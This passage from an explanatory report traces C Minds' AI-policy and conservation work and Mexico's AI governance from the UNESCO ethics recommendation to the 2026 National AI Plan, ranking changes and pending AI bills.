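The lab's next trial with Meta ran in Uruguay from September 2022 to April 2023 and concerned privacy-enhancing technologies, which let an organisation use data while revealing less about the people in them. Removing names is often not enough, because a date of birth, a postcode and a medical visit may together identify one person. A hospital could instead add small random errors to its published statistics, so that totals remain useful but nobody can work out whether a given patient is included. Other techniques let computers analyse data while they stay encrypted.

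The prototype was meant to help companies choose and apply such techniques. Uruguay's data protection authority and its electronic government agency were partners, so the trial involved the officials who could use its results. In 2024, Open Loop published a report on organisations' familiarity with the technologies, their opinions of the prototype and the obstacles to adoption. The report also included recommendations for Uruguay.

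C Minds called the project the world's first policy prototype for these technologies among AI and metaverse companies. Open Loop launched a twin trial in Brazil the same month, so the Uruguayan project was at most joint first.

The Uruguayan trial is also the best-documented example of C Minds' work on data governance, the rules for who may collect, use and share data. The 2018 report had proposed a data sandbox, but the lab's project list includes neither a sandbox nor a data trust. In a data trust, an independent trustee manages data on behalf of the people it is about and decides who may use it. The list covers only then-current projects, so C Minds may have worked on either earlier. The same page has a headline about online privacy guidelines that could benefit more than 30 million Mexican children, but it describes no project to support that figure.

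### fAIr LAC and Jalisco

C Minds also worked with the IDB on fAIr LAC, the bank's initiative for responsible AI in Latin America and the Caribbean. Gómez Mont wrote in her World Economic Forum profile that C Minds was helping to develop the initiative, which she described as a way to make the region fairer and more competitive in AI. C Minds' role was clearest in Jalisco, a state in western Mexico whose capital, Guadalajara, has a large technology industry.

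According to Tec de Monterrey's *Panel, Políticas Públicas y la Inteligencia Artificial*, which describes a panel discussion by project members, four organisations collaborated in Jalisco: the university, the state government's innovation office, C Minds and IDB Lab, the innovation arm of the Inter-American Development Bank. The team developed use cases, meaning specific public problems on which to try AI. Gómez Mont says that C Minds co-founded the project and calls it the first "living lab" in the Global South for social policies that use AI. A living lab tests ideas in real conditions with the people who will use them. Her claim that it was the first is hard to check because many pilots could fit that description.

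Opinno gives two examples of the problems that C Minds, the IDB and their public partners wanted to address in Mexico: pupils leaving school early and young people in conflict with the law. It does not tie either to Jalisco. Both examples show why a responsible-AI project would want to start small. A school could use attendance and marks to identify pupils who are likely to drop out, then offer them tutoring or a grant. A pupil the software misses gets no help, while one it wrongly flags may have to attend an unnecessary meeting or have a teacher who now expects him to fail. A wrong flag is worse for young offenders, because police or courts could treat the prediction as evidence.

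Working with a state was a sensible response to the federal halt, since Jalisco could go ahead without the president's office. In July 2024 its government issued general rules on AI and data governance for the state administration. They require AI systems to be transparent or explainable, and agencies to communicate the systems' limits without exaggerating what they can do. Open Loop and fAIr LAC promoted similar principles, but these were so common by then that the similarity does not show C Minds' influence.

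Besides its work with C Minds, the IDB supports responsible AI in Mexico through Adigital, a Spanish digital economy association. IDB Lab's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Growth in Latin America and the Caribbean* describes a project that Adigital runs in Mexico and four other countries with up to $1.4 million from IDB Lab.

### Drafting UNESCO's recommendation

Gómez Mont's most important international role was at UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. In March 2020 its Director-General appointed 24 experts to draft a global recommendation on the ethics of AI. The experts elected the South African philosopher Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem as chair and Gómez Mont as one of four vice-chairs, according to UNESCO's *Ethics of artificial intelligence*.

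The group worked online for six weeks. Six members, including two of the other vice-chairs but not Gómez Mont, coordinated its working groups. The experts finished a first version in May and put it out to consultation. UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) records more than 800 responses to an online survey, about a thousand participants in meetings and workshops, and over 50,000 comments. The experts revised the draft in response and completed it on 7 September 2020.

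Governments then sent written comments until the end of the year and negotiated the text in two sessions, in April and June 2021. UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021) reports that 102 member states attended the negotiations. UNESCO's General Conference adopted the negotiated text on 24 November 2021. Gómez Mont's profile describes it as "signed by 193 countries", but states do not sign a UNESCO recommendation as they would a treaty, and it is not legally binding.

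She can fairly be said to have helped lead the group that wrote the draft, but her influence on the text is hard to identify because the draft attributes no clause to any one person. It stresses the environment, gender equality and the needs of poorer countries, which it describes as "underrepresented in the AI ethics debate". C Minds shares these concerns, but UNESCO had asked the experts from the start to consider the environment and the global south, and many members could have argued for the same passages. The public and governments also had a chance to change the draft, and governments decided the final wording.

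She later joined the steering committee of Women4Ethical AI, a UNESCO platform of 17 experts that helps governments and companies include women equally in designing and using AI. Its members share research and collect examples of good practice, according to UNESCO's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. UNESCO reported that only 22% of AI professionals were women. Martínez Pinto of C Minds had told Opinno that AI needed more women in leadership and policy as well as in technical jobs.

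Gómez Mont chaired a World Economic Forum council on "AI for Humanity", according to ITIF. It was one of the Forum's Global Future Councils, which are expert groups that discuss and advise on a subject. She also co-founded a Latin American circle within an ethics initiative of the IEEE, the international engineering association. These positions show that international bodies valued her experience and gave her access to policymakers, but they are not evidence that a government or company changed a rule because of her advice.

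### Views on regulation

Gómez Mont argues mainly that Latin America should help write the AI rules it will live under. In her World Economic Forum profile, she describes a "quest for making the ethical debate on AI more inclusive" and mentions work to connect the region to international governance. She also wants countries to base their use of technology on human rights. These views continue the argument she and Zapata made in 2020. They explain why she spent so much time on international bodies while Mexico had no strategy in force, though a seat at UNESCO cannot replace a national regulator.

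In her 2022 interview with Gozain, Del Pozo said that appropriate legal frameworks were crucial because companies had other priorities and did not always see that they could lose their users' trust by using AI carelessly. For example, she said, some companies that offered free health services in rural areas sold users' data to third parties without the users' knowledge or consent. Such services may do good, but patients with no other clinic nearby are in a poor position to refuse them.

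She considered the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, an excellent first approach because it set precautions according to risk. She also repeated two criticisms of it, that risks are difficult to anticipate and that it prohibited black-box algorithms. She thought it was too soon to ban such algorithms in all cases, since some give more accurate results than a person would, and that regulators should ideally decide case by case.

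The second criticism overstates the proposal, which did not ban black-box algorithms as such. It prohibited certain uses of AI, such as social scoring by public authorities, and required high-risk systems to be transparent enough for their users to interpret the results. Her underlying point is still serious. If an opaque program detects cancers that doctors miss, banning it could lead to avoidable deaths, and doctors can check its accuracy against later diagnoses even if nobody can explain each result. The argument is weaker for a program that refuses loans or welfare payments. Nobody learns whether a rejected borrower would have repaid, so errors are harder to find, and applicants need to know why they were refused in order to appeal.

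Case-by-case review allows for this difference, but it needs a regulator with the expertise and staff to examine many systems and the power to stop some of them. A general rule is less precise but costs less to enforce. INAI could deal with the use of personal data, but Mexico had no authority with a general mandate to decide which AI systems were acceptable.

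## C Minds' turn to conservation and Mexico's new search for a strategy, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 the Eon Resilience Lab, which had run C Minds' trials with Meta, split from C Minds and became the Eon Institute, headed by Del Pozo. C Minds kept some policy work. Gómez Mont mentions developing "twin transition" policies with governments, meaning policies that make an economy both greener and more digital, in her World Economic Forum profile. In the Paris Peace Forum's *Tech4Nature Mexico* (2025), C Minds still lists digital policies and ethical frameworks among its activities. But its best-documented projects since 2023 use AI to protect wildlife.

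### AI for Climate and NaturaTech LAC

C Minds turned to conservation gradually. Its main environmental programme, AI for Climate, was under way by 2020, when the Paris Peace Forum published *AI for Climate and Biodiversity*. The forum later chose the programme as a project to expand in 2024–25. AI for Climate works mostly in the Yucatán Peninsula, in south-eastern Mexico, with local and Indigenous communities. C Minds now has a Future of Earth Lab for such work.

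Its marine work seems to be smaller. According to *Regina Cervera*, an IUCN Leaders Forum profile of the lab's project coordinator, Cervera leads AI4Manatees, which aims to give researchers tools to understand the American manatee's ecology more quickly. Manatees live in coastal waters and rivers, where murky water often makes them hard to count.

The largest project is NaturaTech LAC, headed by Gómez Mont, which promotes new technology for conservation in Mexico and six other countries in Latin America and the Caribbean. *NaturaTech LAC*, a record on Early Warning System, a website that tracks development banks, gives the total cost as $7.29 million, of which the IDB provides $3 million. The record lists C Minds as the "borrower" but classes the project as technical cooperation, which the IDB usually finances with grants, so C Minds may not have to repay anything.

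Populer's directory entry *About NaturaTech LAC* names two more funders, the French government and a group called Climate Collective, and describes C Minds as co-leading the project with IDB Lab. The project document, also on the Early Warning System site, cites the lack of a coordinated community linking technology specialists, conservationists and decision-makers as one reason for the project. C Minds had tried to build a similar community around AI policy in 2018.

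Money probably helps explain the change of direction. IA2030Mx's 2020 agenda had little funding, and no government was willing to adopt it. Conservation projects had international funders, and a nature reserve could use the results without waiting for a federal AI strategy.

### Watching jaguars in Yucatán

Tech4Nature Mexico is the most detailed example of how this work is done. The Chinese technology company Huawei and the conservation union IUCN launched the worldwide Tech4Nature partnership in 2020. *From data to impact* (Cervera, 2026) reports that the partnership had supported 13 projects in 11 countries by April 2026. The Mexican project began in 2022 in Dzilam de Bravo, a state reserve of mangroves, lagoons and tropical forest on Yucatán's north coast.

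Jaguars are hard to study because they avoid people and roam over large areas. Panorama's *Harnessing the power of AI and community centered approaches to monitor Jaguars* describes monitoring them as resource-intensive, with no means of surveillance across such vast areas. The team therefore set up audio recorders and camera traps, which take a picture when an animal passes. Some traps have no network connection. Rangers collect images from those traps once a month and upload them for analysis, according to Huawei.

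AI models trained on pictures and recordings that people have labelled then sort the material by species. Telling one jaguar from another is a separate task. Each jaguar has its own pattern of rosettes, the dark rings on its coat, so a person or a program can try to match a new picture with older ones. The pattern differs between the left and right sides, so a single jaguar photographed once from each side can look like two. Sound recordings help with animals that cameras rarely catch, such as birds high in the trees.

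The amount of data makes software necessary. Yucatán Magazine reported that the project collected more than 30,000 photos and 550,000 audio recordings in its first year or so. If each recording lasted only one minute, listening to them all would take one person more than four years of full-time work.

By May 2023 the team had identified at least five jaguars: two males, a female and two cubs, according to Huawei (2023). The cubs are probably the most important finding because they suggest that jaguars were breeding in or near the reserve. When the project later won an award from the mobile phone industry's trade association, Tech4Nature reported that the project had recorded more than 147 species with 26 camera traps and 60 sound recorders.

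The devices detected five jaguars, which is a minimum, not a population estimate. A list of species also does not show whether any species is becoming more common. To learn that, the team would have to repeat the survey over several years with the same number of devices in comparable places.

The evidence on hunting is weaker. After the first year, Tech4Nature wrote that illegal hunting in the reserve had "reportedly decreased" and that the cameras were detecting important species more often. The cameras may have deterred hunters, but hunters may also have moved elsewhere. Better-placed cameras would also take more pictures of animals even if the number of animals stayed the same. A comparison with a similar reserve that had no cameras would be more convincing.

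The state government, the Polytechnic University of Yucatán, the non-profit Rainforest Connection and local residents are partners in the project. C Minds told the Paris Peace Forum that the tools help people manage ecosystems and inform policy. Huawei hopes the system will send alerts when someone hunts or disturbs a jaguar. That would require connected cameras, because pictures that rangers collect weeks later would come too late to stop a hunter.

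Yucatán's government supported the second phase of the Tech4Nature jaguar protection project, which launched in April 2025. Governor Joaquín Díaz Mena said at the launch that conservation could no longer rely only on good intentions or isolated policies, according to AAP's *Phase Two of Tech4Nature Jaguar Protection Project Launched in Mexico*.

Huawei helps to fund the project, supplies the cloud service that processes the data and publishes much of the evidence of success. Its interest is less troubling than Meta's in the Open Loop trials, because the project counts jaguars and does not test a rule that might bind Huawei. The greater risk is that the partners depend on Huawei. If it left, they would need to pay for another cloud service and move years of recordings to it.

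Cameras and microphones in a forest also record people, including residents with a right to be there. Tech4Nature's partners in Spain have commissioned a legal and ethical study of data protection in protected areas, which IUCN's *Tech4Nature 2025* describes as increasingly important as such tools spread. The same problem arises in Dzilam de Bravo, where C Minds' experience with AI ethics should be useful.

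### The National AI Alliance's proposal and its critics

In May 2024, after 13 months of work, a new group called the National AI Alliance (ANIA) presented a proposed national AI agenda for 2024–2030 in the Senate. Its leader, Senator Alejandra Lagunes, had worked in the government behind the 2018 strategy, running CEDN, President Peña Nieto's digital policy unit, for most of his term. The proposal was a new document rather than a revision of that strategy or of IA2030Mx's agenda. It is unclear whether C Minds or its former staff took part.

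ANIA proposed a federal digital agency with an AI office inside it, much like the Office for AI in the 2018 report. It also proposed audits of algorithms. An auditor might, for example, submit the same loan application twice, changing only the applicant's sex, to see whether the decision differs.

UNESCO's 2024 assessment examined how prepared Mexico was to follow the recommendation on AI ethics that Gómez Mont had helped to draft. The British Embassy also renewed its call for a national AI strategy.

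ANIA's critics objected to what the proposal contained or left out. Guerrero criticised its treatment of rights and of biometric identification, the use of faces, fingerprints or other physical features to establish who someone is. Even a camera system that wrongly matches only one face in a thousand with a police list would produce about 1,000 false alarms among a million innocent passers-by. People also can't replace their faces as they would a stolen password.

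Robles Belmont and Sued objected that the proposal neglected computing capacity. Even with an AI office and good audits, a country's researchers may still have to rent foreign computers to train a model. This was a serious gap in an agenda meant to last until 2030, because the cost of computing affects which problems Mexican researchers can work on.

In their 2024 paper on a sovereign AI policy, Ricaurte and colleagues proposed an alternative. They wanted a policy, strategy and action plan that started from the priorities, needs and rights of Mexico's diverse population, with budgets and programmes to follow from these. Their aims included social justice, democratic values, environmental protection and substantive equality, which means equality in people's lives as well as in law.

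Their approach gives a government a better reason to build AI than keeping up with other countries, but it still leaves hard choices. A large data centre in Mexico, for example, would make the country less dependent on foreign companies but would also use a great deal of electricity and perhaps water in a dry region.

### A new digital agency and the end of INAI

Claudia Sheinbaum became president in October 2024, and her government created the Agency for Digital Transformation and Telecommunications (ATDT). Its main purpose is to digitise procedures that people now have to do in person, according to the OECD database entry *Propuesta de Agenda Nacional de la Inteligencia Artificial para México 2024-2030*. ANIA had asked for a digital agency, but Sheinbaum had already created one as mayor of Mexico City, so the creation of ATDT is poor evidence that ANIA persuaded her.

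Mexico also abolished the autonomous institute INAI, which closed in March 2025. Most of its work on personal data passed to the Ministry of Anticorruption and Good Government. Supporters argued that autonomous bodies were expensive and duplicated the work of ministries.

The change matters for AI because the 2018 report had given INAI the task of privacy reform, and INAI had supported the Open Loop trial. The ministry can still act against a company that misuses data, but it is in a weaker position when a complaint concerns another part of the federal government, since both answer to the president. Federal agencies hold a lot of personal data and increasingly use AI.

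### The Chapultepec principles and the National AI Plan

On 29 January 2026 ATDT and the science ministry, Secihti, published the ten Chapultepec principles for AI. The official text, *Principios de Chapultepec* (Secihti and ATDT, 2026), is a declaration of ethics and good practice. According to the launch statement (Secihti and ATDT, 2026), it is meant to guide how people design, use and evaluate AI systems in Mexico. One principle requires a human being to be responsible for every automated public decision, and another calls for transparency about algorithms.

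If a federal system rejects a student's scholarship application, the student should therefore be able to find an official who answers for the decision. The 2018 guide for federal agencies had similar aims and also included a procedure for judging a system's impact. The new principles have the advantage of coming from a government with more than four years left in office.

ATDT also drew up a National AI Plan, which the government presented in April 2026. Few people noticed it until September. Aristegui Noticias' *México busca consolidar 'soberanía tecnológica' con Plan Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2026) summarises its main projects:

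- a supercomputer called Coatlicue, costing about 6 billion pesos, with construction due to begin in June 2026
- a public AI training centre with 10,000 students in its first intake
- an "AI factory" in which 100 experts design software for public use
- a $7 million modernisation of a government data centre in Aguascalientes, with a second site planned in Tulancingo

The plan's stated aim is to avoid technological dependence on foreign corporations. Coatlicue partly addresses the criticism that Robles Belmont and Sued had made of ANIA. The training centre, however, relies on an alliance with 14 global technology companies. That may be the quickest way to teach 10,000 people, but students who learn on one company's products often keep using them.

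El Economista's *México tiene una política de IA, pero está rezagada* (2026) treats the plan as a national policy that the government has begun to carry out. In his newspaper column *Plan Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial (PNIA)*, Salazar (2026) praised the plan as well structured and realistic, but pointed out that it is neither a law nor a decree and has no mechanisms for implementation. He wrote that it would have to take another form to be binding.

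Later in September, specialists meeting at UNAM, the national university, complained that Mexico still lacked a national vision for AI (Navarrete Lezama, 2026, *Avanza ley de IA entre alertas por falta de una estrategia nacional*). In October a newspaper column, Hora Cero's *La Estrategia Nacional de IA* (2026), said that Mexico's "first" national AI strategy was late and promised more than it scheduled. The column may refer to the April plan or to a later text. Either way, calling it the "first" overlooks the 2018 strategy.

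Mexico has arguably had a government AI strategy again since April 2026, though it has no legal force. It is stronger than the 2018 strategy because it includes projects with known budgets and because the government published it about a year and a half into a six-year term instead of near the end of one. A finished supercomputer would be harder to ignore than a list of five actions, but a future president could drop the strategy as easily as López Obrador dropped the first.

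### From 22nd to 77th

Mexico has fallen in Oxford Insights' index of government readiness for AI since the firm worked with C Minds, mostly because the index now covers more countries. Mexico was 22nd in the ranking cited in 2018, 68th in 2023, 71st in 2024 and 77th in 2025. The first edition ranked only the 35 countries that then belonged to the OECD, most of them rich, while later editions covered nearly the whole world.

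| Edition | Mexico's place | Governments ranked | Share of the others ranked below Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, cited in 2018 | 22nd | 35 | 38% |
| 2023 | 68th | 193 | 65% |
| 2024 | 71st | 188 | 63% |
| 2025 | 77th | 195 | 61% |

Mexico ranked in the lower half of a small group of rich countries in the first edition and has ranked in the upper half of a much larger group since, so the first ranking is not comparable with the others. The later rankings suggest a slow decline relative to other countries, but Oxford Insights reorganised the index in 2025, so the move from 71st to 77th may partly reflect the new method.

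The scores for separate subjects are more informative. A study by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian research centre, compared Mexico with nine other emerging economies, according to El Economista. In the 2025 index Mexico scored 35 out of 100 for policy capacity, which measures whether a government has a vision for AI and enough commitment to it. This was the lowest score of the ten countries; Brazil scored 88 and India 96. The data predate the April plan, which should raise Mexico's score in a later edition.

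Mexico also came last of the ten for resilience, the ability to cope with security risks and technical disruption. It did better on infrastructure, where it scored 52 points and Brazil scored 65.5.

Mexico does better on other indices. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, which covers the wider economy, ranks Mexico second among the same ten countries, just behind Thailand. The Latin American AI Index for 2025 ranks it eighth of 18, with 47 points against a regional average of about 43, according to Hora Cero. Mexico's companies and workers may therefore be better prepared for AI than its government.

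### Many bills and no general law

Mexico still had no general AI law in early December 2026, but it had rules on particular subjects. El Economista's *México regula la inteligencia artificial por sectores mientras aplaza la ley general* (2026) lists rules on cloning artists and on algorithms that manage workers. Mexican companies that offer services in Europe also have to follow European rules.

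State legislatures have been more active on AI than Congress. By August 2026 they had received 200 AI proposals and approved 39, according to El Economista's *Hay 200 iniciativas estatales vinculadas con la inteligencia artificial en México* (2026). Chiapas was the only state without a proposal. This state-by-state activity is an argument for a general law, which in Mexico can set common rules for federal, state and municipal authorities. Without such a law, a company selling the same hiring software nationwide may face different duties in each state.

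Several bills are competing in Congress. In February, Senator Ruiz Ruiz (2026) of the governing party, Morena, introduced one for a national AI law. In November, the Mexican Academy of Communication announced that it had made 58 proposals on a Senate bill after a review by 12 academics. It had also joined discussions of another bill that deputies Patricia Mercado and Mariana Benítez were preparing, according to Quadratín's *Presentó AMDC 58 propuestas al Senado para fortalecer ley sobre IA* (2026).

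Legislators disagree about how much a general law should contain. At the UNAM meeting that Navarrete Lezama reported, Senator Rolando Zapata Bello wanted a flexible law that would separate risky systems from those that companies could regulate themselves, and would oblige the state to issue a national AI strategy. A new president could then change the strategy but could not lawfully go without one, which would address what went wrong after 2018. The deputy Hugo Luna Vázquez preferred a short law, a "flight plan", with the details left to reforms in fields such as health, education and finance.

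Salma Jalife, president of the digital policy centre Centro México Digital, doubted that legislators should write rules for AI systems they did not yet understand. She also warned that Mexico lacked the investment, infrastructure and skills to develop its own technology. Her caution about legislating early is reasonable for technical requirements, which quickly become outdated, but less persuasive for basic duties that do not depend on how the software works, such as telling people that software made a decision about them.

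On 3 December 2026 Sheinbaum called AI regulation "indispensable" and announced that forums with specialists and legislators would begin in 2027, according to *Sheinbaum considera indispensable regular la inteligencia artificial en México* (Gutierrez, 2026). The forums will cover education, business, public services and data centres, among other subjects. *México no puede quedarse atrás en la regulación de la IA* (Castillo Vázquez, 2026) reported that Sheinbaum said Mexico could not fall behind other countries but needed a discussion to avoid mistakes. She had already asked a visitor from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, for the company's views on regulation, and OpenAI had shared them.

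In September, Congress was aiming to finish a general law by the end of 2026. Morena and its allies, who control both chambers, are unlikely to pass one before the president's forums have taken place.
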